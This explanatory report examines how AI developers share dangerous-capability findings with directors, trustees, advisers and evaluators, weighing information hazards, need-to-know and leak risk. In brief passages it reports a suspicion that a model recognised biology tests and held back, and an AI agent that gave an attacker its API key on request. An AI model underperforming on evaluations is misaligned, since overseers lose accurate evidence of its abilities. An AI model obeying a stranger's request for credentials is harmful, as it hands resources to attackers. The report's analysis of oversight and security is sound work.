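# Showing dangerous-capability findings to outside overseers of AI companies: legal, security and information-hazard limits

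## Who the outside overseers are and what they might need to see

The outside overseers of an AI company are the independent directors, trustees, advisers and external evaluators who have a role in checking it but are not its employees. They judge whether the company is handling its risks well, and some of them can replace its leaders. They need evidence to do this, and some of the best evidence could also help someone cause serious harm. Examples include a transcript in which a model coaches a user through hazardous laboratory work, or a description of an unpatched software vulnerability. A developer therefore has to decide what it can legally show each overseer and what it is wise to show.

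Much of this evidence comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do rather than what it usually does or what its maker permits. When the ability tested could contribute to severe harm, the result, along with its methods and transcripts, is a dangerous-capability finding. Developers publish part of what they learn in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, has chapters on training data, the company's own use of the model, biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, and safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also issues a risk report every three to six months on whether the benefits of its models justify their dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to cut passages from the public version to comply with the law, to protect trade secrets or privacy,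 or because someone could use them to do harm, and an overseer who reads only that version can't check whether the cuts were justified.

Test results were one of two developments that made the question pressing in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, rated the model Critical for cybersecurity capability, a first for the company. OpenAI says this means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's determination that the newer model is again Critical for cybersecurity and is High, one level lower, for biology and chemistry.

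Developers also began to give outsiders more access. In January Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, reported that external evaluators often get limited use of the model, limited information and little time. By 15 October, according to Reuters, Anthropic had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's list of what they may receive, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. So more people outside the companies can now see material that a thief or terrorist would want.

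### What each overseer can decide

An independent director sits on the board without holding an executive job and votes on whatever comes before it, including who runs the company. The board may never vote on the release of a particular model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approve the risk report and decide what to deploy, and only then send the report and their decision to the board. The board and the trustees must approve the report themselves when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. A director there therefore usually learns of a decision after the executives have made it, and must then choose whether to challenge it.

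Trustees belong to a body outside a company's board that can influence the company by changing its directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors but, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Trustees need not be technical experts. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* names a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, a national security specialist and an experimental physicist among the Trust's members. Raw test results that are informative to the physicist may mean very little to the economist, which bears on any claim that trustees must see them.

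An adviser has no vote and can influence a decision only by persuading the people who make it. That influence can still be considerable, because an adviser may see a finding before the directors do. Anthropic usually asks trusted outside experts to comment on a draft risk report, and it sends any comments it has received to the chief executive with the report.

An external evaluator tests a model, or examines the developer's own tests, and can influence whether and in what form the developer releases it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one example. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, got access to the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model had refused only 2.1% of the requests in one benchmark of hazardous tasks. Earlier models had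 refused all of them under the same condition. Although SecureBio could not block the release, OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, and released the model on 17 November.

Government institutes test models too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has evaluated the company's models for cyber and chemical-biological capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to examine Astra before deployment. An overseer may want to read the results of these institutes' tests.

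An overseer has reason to want results from more than one tester, because testers disagree. On thezvi's reading of the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI's own biological tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while two outside evaluators differed: Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. The blogger suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. Nobody can check that guess from scores alone, and the transcripts needed to check it are the sensitive part of the results.

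### Five kinds of material

A developer's sensitive material is easier to think about when sorted by what an outsider would gain from a leak.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines without the developer's safeguards and train it further, and the developer can't get the copy back. Developers guard weights even from their own staff. Anthropic (2026) describes plans to give employees only temporary access, for a stated reason and with a colleague's approval, and to have them do research with tools that don't need direct access to the weights. OpenAI encrypts the saved versions of Astra.

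Access to a model without safeguards is less valuable to a thief, but still very valuable. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters, called classifiers, to block what the training misses. For testing, they also make versions without some or all of these safeguards. SecureBio had one that it calls "railfree", with neither safeguard for biology. Someone who stole the login to such a version could question it freely until the developer noticed and cut off access, and would keep the answers.

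Biological and chemical findings range from a single score to full transcripts, and a leak does more damage the more detail it contains. A would-be attacker learns from a score mainly that the model is worth trying, whereas a transcript may contain the help itself. But the same knowledge has good uses. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind, quoted in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), points out that the information behind a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. A leaked finding can stay dangerous for years, because nobody can make such knowledge harmless by withdrawing it from circulation, and biology has no equivalent of a software update that goes out to everyone in a week.

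Cyber findings include working knowledge of how to break into other people's computers. Here the possible victims are the makers and users of the affected software, who may have no connection with the AI developer at all. The danger is acute while the flaw is open and falls as people install the fix. Real cases exist. During testing GPT-6 Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it was disclosing to the people who maintain the software, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. In a later test by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that disclosure of those was under way. (The fifteen hardest challenges in that test defeated every model.)

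The last kind of information concerns the developer's own security, such as where the weights are stored, who can access them and which alarms an intruder would set off. These details do no direct harm, but they could help someone steal the weights, so Anthropic describes its defences to the public only in outline. An overseer has good reason to ask for more, because a developer's promise to contain a dangerous model depends on how well the weights are protected.

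These kinds of material can overlap. When staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user, they found two new flaws in it. Any record of those flaws was both a cyber finding and a description of the developer's own weak points.

### Reading, using and holding

Giving an overseer "access to the model" can mean letting them read a result, use the model, or hold its weights, and these carry very different risks.

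An overseer who reads a result sees only what other people chose to test and write down, but this can be enough for a serious judgement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For that review, METR had the draft of an internal review and Anthropic's responses to more than two dozen questions, and it tried to mark where its conclusions depended on evidence the public could not see. A careless or dishonest reader can leak only what they were shown.

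Someone who uses the model can ask questions that nobody at the company thought of. The weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra came to light this way. Every version with its full safeguards refused every request on that benchmark, so an overseer who read only those results would have seen a perfect record. An evaluator with a less protected version could see how much of that record depended on the filters, which an attacker might get round. But the same freedom lets a user produce new hazardous material that isn't in any existing file. The developer still controls the connection, so it can record each question, limit the topics and cut the user off. Developers already restrict use in this way. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said publicly how strong the model was at cybersecurity, and at first it reserved the model's most advanced cyber work for a group of testers.

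Someone who holds the weights is free of all those limits, so Anthropic's policy treats harm through the use of its products and harm through theft of weights as separate routes to catastrophe, each with its own precautions. Directors, trustees and advisers probably don't need to possess the weights for any decision they make. Evaluators who study a model's inner workings come closest to needing them, but even they can work on the developer's premises, as Goodfire's researchers are to do at OpenAI. OpenAI's list of resources for its assessors includes "model checkpoints", which are saved sets of weights. The phrase could mean permission to run a checkpoint on OpenAI's machines, or it could mean possession of the file, which is much broader access.

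### The example case

An invented company will serve as the test case for each of the legal and practical limits. It is a Delaware corporation preparing to release a new AI model that it developed. Shortly before the release, its staff learn that the model gives expert-level help with a task involving a pathogen, and that it has found a flaw in widely used software for which no patch yet exists. The case does not use the technical content of these findings.

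Both findings are plausible. The cyber finding resembles what OpenAI reported about Astra. In biology, SecureBio reported that versions of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 60% on a virology test, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%. That score excludes questions the model refused, and skill on a written test is not the same as skill in a laboratory, but a company would still have to take such a result seriously.

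The developer must decide what to show five people:

- The director is an independent member of the board and a US citizen.
- The London trustee is a British citizen who lives in London.
- The cleared trustee is a US citizen with a Top Secret clearance, which is the US government's decision that a person may receive classified information up to that level.
- The adviser is paid by the developer and also advises an investor in the company.
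- The evaluator works for a nonprofit and is an Indian citizen in the United States on a work visa.

These overseers want the material for different purposes. The director has to judge whether the board should step in before the release. The two trustees have to judge whether the directors are doing their job, and a candid account of the findings and any staff dissent might help them more than a transcript. The adviser has been asked for an opinion on the risk analysis. Only the evaluator has an obvious reason to use the model with its safeguards off. The pathogen finding may be wrong or may understate what the model can do, so someone outside the company ought to try the model.

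The person with the best reason to see the dangerous material in detail is not the one the developer can most easily show it to. The evaluator is a foreign citizen, which matters under US export law even though she works in the United States. The cleared trustee has passed the strictest vetting of the five, but a government vetted her for access to its own secrets, and her task may require no more detail than the London trustee's. The adviser may understand the biology better than anyone on the board, but also has a second client who would want to know whether the release will be delayed.

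## Information hazard: when a finding is itself dangerous

The developer in the example case could turn away all five overseers, whatever their citizenship, clearance or other clients, on the ground that the findings are too dangerous to show to anyone. This kind of danger is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined it as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm".

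The danger of a leaked transcript depends on whether the model's advice about the pathogen is correct, because wrong advice would mostly waste an attacker's time. The developer can't know whether the advice is correct until experts have checked it. If those experts work elsewhere, the developer would have to show them the transcript before knowing how dangerous it is.

Bostrom doesn't weigh the harms of information against its benefits, so a developer can correctly call a finding an information hazard and still not know whether to withhold it. His catalogue is more useful for showing how a finding could do harm. Four of the types he lists fit capability findings.

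A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In a capability finding, the equivalent would be laboratory steps or working attack code. An idea hazard can arise without such details. Bostrom points out that merely showing that something is possible, as with the atomic bomb, can make others more likely to attempt it. A credible report that an AI model can coach a novice through a hazardous procedure might have the same effect.

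An attention hazard comes from pointing at one item among many that are already public. An expert who names a particular pathogen or program shortens an attacker's otherwise huge search for the best method. A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy. Bostrom gives the example of a bad role model. A transcript can also be a template, because it shows how a skilled tester worded and ordered the requests, and a reader could try the same approach on another company's model.

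Removing details from a document therefore deals with the data hazard but may leave the other hazards in place. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### Danger to the public and danger to the company

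Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is too broad to settle disputes between a company and its overseers. It covers embarrassment and the loss of intellectual property to a rival, so a test result that makes the chief executive look careless would qualify. A manager who withholds a file because it is an information hazard has therefore explained very little unless he also says who would be hurt.

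In the narrower sense, a finding is dangerous if it could hurt people outside the company, and this is the kind of danger that could justify keeping it from an overseer. A stolen trade secret helps a competitor, an embarrassing document damages the company's reputation, and a record of negligence may lose it a lawsuit, but none of these gives a stranger the means to hurt anyone. A confidentiality agreement protects a trade secret fairly well, since a court can order compensation if the reader breaks it, but no compensation makes up for an epidemic. Embarrassment is a poor reason to keep something from an overseer, because a large part of the job is finding out what the executives would rather not discuss.

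Developers draw these distinctions in writing, as Anthropic does in its grounds for redacting its public risk reports. Anthropic redacted proprietary information, information that could help an attacker, and preliminary analyses that staff were still refining from an earlier document, the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Unfinished analysis is seldom dangerous to the public, but it may well be what an overseer most wants to read, since staff often write their doubts into early drafts and remove them later.

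A single fact can also move from one category to another. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed that August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, and Anthropic conceded that an attacker could probably have found a job with one of its vendors. While the gap was open, a description of it would have shown attackers how to reach an unfiltered model. Anthropic published the description after closing the gap, when it was mostly an embarrassment.

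### The layers of a finding

A capability finding has several layers, and an overseer can receive some without the rest. The table lists the layers of the pathogen finding in the example case, from least to most detailed.

| Layer | What a leak would give an attacker | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: the model gives expert-level help with a task involving a pathogen | Encouragement to try this model | Anyone who votes or advises on the release |
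| Scores: results beside those of human experts and earlier models, with and without safeguards | A better idea of which model to try, and of how well its safeguards work | Anyone who votes or advises on the release |
| Test design: the topics, the experts, the time and computing power allowed | Clues to which steps are hard, if it includes the questions themselves | Anyone judging whether the tests were sound |
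| Transcripts: the requests and the model's full answers | Possibly the help itself | A specialist checking whether the answers are correct |
| Usable product: a finished protocol or design | The means of doing harm | Almost nobody |

The order is only a guide, because a single word, such as the name of the pathogen, can be more dangerous than a page of numbers. In the cyber finding, a skilled attacker would know where to look if even a one-line verdict named the flawed software. The developer can leave out both names and still tell a director what the model can do.

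Specialists in the field want much of the less detailed material to be public. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what developers should report about their evaluations, starting with chemical and biological tests. They think the public should be able to see, among other things, what the evaluations test, how the developer conducts them and how the results inform its decisions. Two of the standard's contributors work at SecureBio, so at least some of the people behind it take the hazard seriously. If the public should have this information, a director with a duty of confidentiality should have at least as much.

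Practice falls short of that. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight developers and found their methods and results often very opaque, perhaps because the developers wanted to limit information hazards. The publicly described benchmark was the exception, but models' scores on it rose towards the maximum so quickly that it soon became a poor measure of the remaining risk. Developers also have reason to keep test questions secret because a future model may learn the answers in training if the questions spread online. That justifies keeping the questions off the internet, but has no bearing on whether a trustee may see them.

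*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of an Anthropic model based on public evidence, shows how much a reader can learn from the upper layers. Anthropic had concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed that it probably could not. But they noted that the conclusion relied heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also estimated that the human participants in one biological design task had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, which might make the model look weaker than it is.

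The reviewers needed more than the verdict to find both problems, but they didn't need any hazardous material. They could not check whether the experts had judged the model's answers correctly, because that would take the transcripts and someone qualified to read them. How much an overseer needs to see therefore depends on the evidence behind the verdict. When a developer relies on the personal judgement of a few experts, nobody can repeat that judgement from only the scores and a description of the test.

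How much detail directors need also depends on the decision they face. To choose between release and delay, they need the verdict, the scores, the weaknesses of the tests and an account of any disagreement among staff. To decide whether to add safeguards, they need to know more specifically which kinds of request get through and how often. That information can be brief. In SecureBio's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra, a single refusal rate was enough to show that something had gone badly wrong. Engineers repairing the fault would probably want to read the conversations, while the directors would want to know that the repair had worked.

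### The bird flu papers of 2011

People in scientific publishing argued over dividing a finding in this way long before AI developers did. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read both papers. The board, a panel of outside experts, could give advice but could not forbid publication.

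In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let a reader repeat the work. In Bostrom's terms, it proposed to release the idea and withhold the data. Fouchier had already made the idea public that September, when he described his result at a conference in Malta. The government said it would set up a way for people with a legitimate need, such as those who monitor flu strains or develop vaccines, to see the full papers.

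That plan failed because nobody could work out how to run it. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries and who would hold the papers, then trust many recipients to keep a short list of mutations secret. A World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012 concluded that no one could settle these questions quickly and that it was better to publish in full after a delay. US law also created obstacles. Freedom-of-information requests might have reached papers the government held. US export rules exempt openly published research, but details that researchers had agreed to withhold might lose the exemption, and sending them to a colleague abroad might then require a licence.

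The board met again in March 2012 and reversed its advice. By then it had revised manuscripts. Many people had assumed from the early reports that the ferrets infected through the air had died, and Fouchier had made clear that they had not. Members also heard that knowing the mutations could help people watch for dangerous strains in nature. They voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May.

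The Dutch government told Fouchier that he still needed an export licence before he could send the revised manuscript to *Science*. He argued that his work was basic research, which the European rules exempt, but applied under protest. The authorities granted the licence in April and *Science* published the paper in June. Erasmus then challenged the requirement, but in September 2013 a district court held that the exemption did not cover the paper. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether Fouchier had needed the licence.

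Limited sharing could still work for an AI developer, whose overseers are a handful of people it already knows by name. The American plan had to serve a worldwide profession whose members nobody had listed. The more useful lesson is that a secure channel takes time to design. Officials tried to invent one while two journals waited, and a developer that starts in the week before a release will probably do no better. First impressions of a hazard can also be unreliable. The board changed its advice within about three months, partly because it had learned more about what the experiment had found.

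AI companies now also withhold sensitive details from the findings they publish. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026) describes five cases that Anthropic made public in September. One concerned a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals and spreads through the air. Anthropic published the subject of the research but withheld the institutions, the countries and the specific techniques.

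### The argument for keeping findings inside the company

A developer that wants to show its overseers nothing can argue as follows:

1. The finding would help someone cause grave harm.
2. Every additional reader makes a leak more likely.
3. Nobody can undo a leak.
4. The overseers can do their work without the finding.
5. The developer is a reliable judge of which findings are hazardous.

Therefore the finding should stay inside.

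Critics say that people in the field overstate how much such findings help attackers. *How to Solve AI Biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a December 2024 research review by a team from Stanford, MIT and other institutions that essentially concluded that the AI models of the day posed no immediate biological risk. According to the post, OpenAI had reversed its own assessment by April 2025. The sceptics may have been right about the models they studied, but their conclusion can't be applied to a much stronger model that nobody outside the developer has tested.

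A better objection is that some leaks would add little to what a determined attacker can already get. The post also quotes newspaper reporters who found that publicly available assistants had described, in clear detail, how to buy genetic material and turn it into weapons. A leaked transcript containing the same answers would do little extra damage. In the example case, the developer has reason to think that its unreleased model goes further than public ones, so a leak of the pathogen transcripts would probably be dangerous. That concern is much weaker for the verdict, which outsiders may guess anyway once the model is on sale.

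The claim about additional readers is true, but it doesn't establish how much risk each one adds. Developers already accept many readers of their own choosing. Anthropic, for example, has committed to sharing its final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Those reports are not raw transcripts, and employees work under controls that don't apply to a trustee reading at home. Still, a company that shares a document with 200 employees needs a specific reason to withhold it from five overseers.

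Nobody can undo a leak of the pathogen finding. But the cyber finding will stop being dangerous once users have a fix, so a developer could reasonably wait until then to tell some overseers which software is affected.

Overseers can nearly always manage without the usable product, but they need the verdict and the scores, because otherwise they would be voting on a risk that nobody had described to them. Some opponents of secrecy add that it hinders the people who build defences, a concern raised at the Geneva meeting about flu surveillance. Anthropic said that it had disclosed its filter failure partly so that other developers would check for the same gap, and it shared findings from its September cases with governments and other AI companies where it thought this appropriate. But this is mainly an argument for telling health agencies, software makers and rival developers. A trustee doesn't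 build defences, so her claim to see a finding has to rest on the decision she must take.

The weakest premise is the one about the developer's own judgement, because the developer both classifies the finding and gains if nobody sees it. A developer about to release a model has a lot of money at stake, and outsiders can't test its claim that a finding is too dangerous to show them. The developer also chooses the threshold for its own models. The Next Web reported that Anthropic moved its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from models that could "significantly help" an attacker to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give significant help but concluded that they had not reached the new threshold. There may be good technical reasons for the change, but an overseer would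 still want to see the evidence for that conclusion.

In the same report, Anthropic admitted that its February report had overlooked the contractors' platforms altogether, and it raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low. This counts in the company's favour, because a company that used secrecy only to protect itself would have had good reason to leave this out. The admission is also evidence that an honest developer can be wrong about its own hazards for eleven months, which is a good reason to have outsiders check its assessments.

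Anthropic's policy in effect accepts this. When the company sends a risk report for formal external review, it may remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, so it will not cut passages merely because they are sensitive or might leak. But the policy requires such a review only when a model has passed a high threshold in automating AI research and Anthropic has removed information from the public report that matters for assessing the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any other time, but had not done so by August, according to The Next Web.

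Outside reviewers with private access have nevertheless published critical conclusions. After reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) said that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. A board needs to hear this kind of criticism of the evidence, and METR could make it without publishing what it had seen.

In biology, SecureBio has published a report on one of Anthropic's risk reports. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 cite it as an example of what they regard as the minimum, in which an assessor receives all the non-public data behind the company's decision, gets answers to follow-up questions, and publishes its conclusions about the risk. They found no sign that anyone had done this for the chemical and biological risks of Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic had let outsiders examine a similar version of the model for other dangers. They called the omission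 highly concerning.

If the developer in the example case relied on information hazard alone, it could withhold the finished protocol from all five overseers and the transcripts from all but the evaluator. The evaluator has a good case for seeing the transcripts, because someone has to check whether the model's advice is correct. The director could insist on seeing the verdict, the scores and the known faults of the tests without learning the name of the pathogen.

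## Need-to-know: how much risk each additional reader adds

Under the need-to-know rule, a person sees sensitive information only if a specific task requires it, so the evaluator gets the transcripts and the director gets only a summary. Governments developed the rule for military and intelligence secrets, where people often mistake being trusted or senior for needing to know.

A security clearance shows that the government trusts a person, but need-to-know also requires that the person's work depend on the information. An intelligence officer with a Top Secret clearance who works on Korea should not read Top Secret files about Brazil. High rank doesn't remove this requirement. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate the work of large research teams, developers should have internal controls that stop even the chief executive from bypassing the rules on how staff use the models.

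Compartmentalisation is the usual way to put need-to-know into practice. An organisation gives each person only the information their work requires, so that one careless or dishonest person can't give away everything. But fewer people then see how the information fits together. When Anthropic sends a risk report for full external review, it may divide the sections among reviewers by expertise, as long as at least one reviewer sees each section. A biologist who reads only the biology section can't leak the cyber section or notice if the two contradict each other.

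AI companies usually decide for themselves who needs to know what. A manager who would rather not give a trustee bad news can say that she doesn't need it. The rule is harder to abuse if the manager has to say what decision the trustee faces and whether the withheld fact could change it. A trustee deciding whether to replace a director for ignoring a warning needs to read the warning, but probably not the laboratory protocol that prompted it.

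### The arithmetic of extra readers

The usual argument for limiting readers is that each one might leak, whether by gossiping, losing a laptop or typing a password into a fake login page. A simple calculation with illustrative probabilities gives a rough sense of how much this matters, though the real probabilities could be very different.

Suppose 200 employees read a document and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that nobody leaks it that year is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 81.9%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 18.1%. For n readers who each have a chance p of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

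| Who reads the document | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 200 employees at 0.1% each | 18.1% |
| The same 200, plus five overseers at 0.1% each | 18.5% |
| The same 200, plus five overseers at 2% each | 26.0% |
| 10 employees at 0.1% each | 1.0% |
| The same 10, plus one overseer at 2% | 3.0% |
| The same 10, plus five overseers at 2% each | 10.5% |

An extra reader raises the risk of a leak by slightly less than their own chance of leaking, because in some years somebody else would have leaked the document anyway. If 200 employees already have a document, adding five overseers who are as careful as the staff barely changes the risk. Adding five who are each twenty times as likely to leak raises it substantially, and if each had a 3.9% chance, the five together would be as likely to leak it as all 200 employees.

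The last three rows matter for dangerous-capability findings because a developer may share a risk report widely while letting only a few specialists read the transcripts behind it. Adding five leaky readers to a group of ten multiplies the risk by about ten. An overseer who says "200 people have already seen this" has a good argument only if those 200 people saw the same material she is asking for.

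### What the calculation leaves out

Real leaks aren't independent of one another. If 200 employees open a file on the same server, a thief who breaks into that server gets the file without any of them making a mistake. One more reader on that server adds hardly any opportunity for theft, whereas a reader who receives the file by personal email creates a second place to steal it from. A trustee who uses the company's system to read a report therefore adds less risk than an equally discreet trustee who reads it at home.

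The calculation also treats the chance of a leak as a fixed trait of each person. But an attacker who wants a particular document will look for the reader who is easiest to fool or rob, and may spend months on them. Averages from ordinary office life are weak evidence of how someone will fare against such an attacker.

The calculation also counts a leak of one sentence the same as a leak of the whole file, and it covers only one year. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of the 200 employees leaks over five years is about 63%, which is a reason to end a reader's access when the task is over.

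Finally, the calculation includes the risk each reader adds but not the benefit. Anthropic notes in its policy that employees who receive the full risk report will be able to object if the public version leaves out something important. Having fewer readers reduces the chance of a leak, but also the chance that someone will object to a misleading omission.

### 200 employees and five overseers

Anthropic gives at least 200 employees its unredacted risk reports and promises a minimally redacted version to all "regular-clearance" staff, its own term for a level of internal access unrelated to government clearance. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust get "the underlying Risk Report" and the staff's feedback. That phrase most naturally means the full text, and a trustee who received less than those 200 employees would have good reason to ask why, but the policy doesn't use the word "unredacted"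 there as it does for the employees.

A developer could reply that trustees are easier targets than employees. The developer publishes the names of its directors and trustees, so an attacker knows whom to write to, but would have to work out which employees have the full report. Trustees usually have other jobs and may read company papers on a home computer that the developer doesn't update or monitor. A twentyfold difference in risk isn't absurd under those conditions.

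But the developer can change those conditions. It can lend the trustee a managed laptop, whose software and security settings the developer controls, or ask her to read the report in a secure reading room. If she refuses both, the developer has a fair reason to keep the report from her. Otherwise, the reply justifies only some inconvenience, not withholding the report.

### Leaks through third parties

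Contractors can leak, as well as employees and overseers. In April 2026 Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, to a small group of companies so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the plan. One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group had used that person's credentials to get in. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems (CBS News, *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) and said it had found no sign of a breach beyond the vendor.

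In its August risk report, Anthropic confirmed unauthorised access to its models. According to The Next Web, the company had received a tip in April and found that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a secret code that lets a program use a model. The access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the weights. The dates fit the April reports, so this may well be the same episode, although The Next Web doesn't connect the two. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it unlikely that anyone had used the access for biological weapons and worried more about distillation, in which someone trains another model on the model's answers.

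This makes it harder for a developer to argue that material is safe as long as only insiders and their suppliers have it. It also suggests that evaluators can be a weak point, because the contractor in SiliconANGLE's account did evaluation work for Anthropic. Software suppliers can be one too. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a report that AI agents had reached the company's business systems through third-party software.

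### How an evaluator divides its secrets

METR has published an unusually detailed account of how it protects what developers show it. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation, and puts the level in the name of each document and chat channel so that nobody has to remember it. Information about unreleased models is among the most restricted. Only the researchers evaluating such a model can see its answers, and they work on a separate, secret copy of the evaluation software.

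METR also gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. They call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Using the codenames all the time makes staff less likely to reveal the real names in a lift or a restaurant.

Some of the mistakes METR warns its staff about would be easy for a trustee to make. The title of a calendar event may appear on the screen outside a meeting room. Confirming that METR does not have access to one model helps the listener narrow down which models it does have. A bet on a public forecasting site can reveal what the bettor knows. METR does background checks when it hires, has new staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

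METR manages its staff's computers, restricts which programs can run on them, and allows logins to most services only from approved devices. It encrypts certain sensitive files so that only authorised devices can decrypt them.

These measures were in place by February 2026 but did not prevent two security incidents that spring, which METR (2026) disclosed on 31 August. In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app written largely by an AI. A fault in the app silently disabled the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and got one of the agents to reveal its API key by asking for it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations routinely use huge numbers of credits,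 and partly because there was no bill that might have revealed the theft.

The stolen key gave access only to public models, because the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive. Compartmentalisation therefore limited the damage to financial cost and inconvenience, as intended.

This worked less well in May. Hackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to the newest models, spent some time trying to break into METR. They used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses, tried passwords and sent staff fraudulent messages. METR had also accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results through the website where it displays transcripts. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but it included some material from restricted models by mistake. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had probed that part of the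 site too, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the flaw or taken anything private.

METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, though in May that was partly luck. Compartments protect only the files that people store correctly, and METR learned of the mistake from a stranger. It has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a head of security and tightened its rules about using METR credentials on personal equipment. A trustee has no security team, so a developer that shows material to one has to expect the same kinds of mistake.

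An evaluator can also be a more valuable target than any one trustee, because it may hold several companies' secrets. According to METR's list of its publications, its staff tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 and found weaknesses in the systems both companies use to monitor their own AI agents. A thief who stole the full records could learn about both developers' defences.

### Why model weights need a stricter rule

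For model weights, the standard scale of protection comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute that published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. It has five security levels, and each describes the strongest kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt.
- SL3: criminal gangs and malicious insiders.
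- SL4: routine operations by leading state hacking agencies and organisations of similar ability.
- SL5: the highest-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations.

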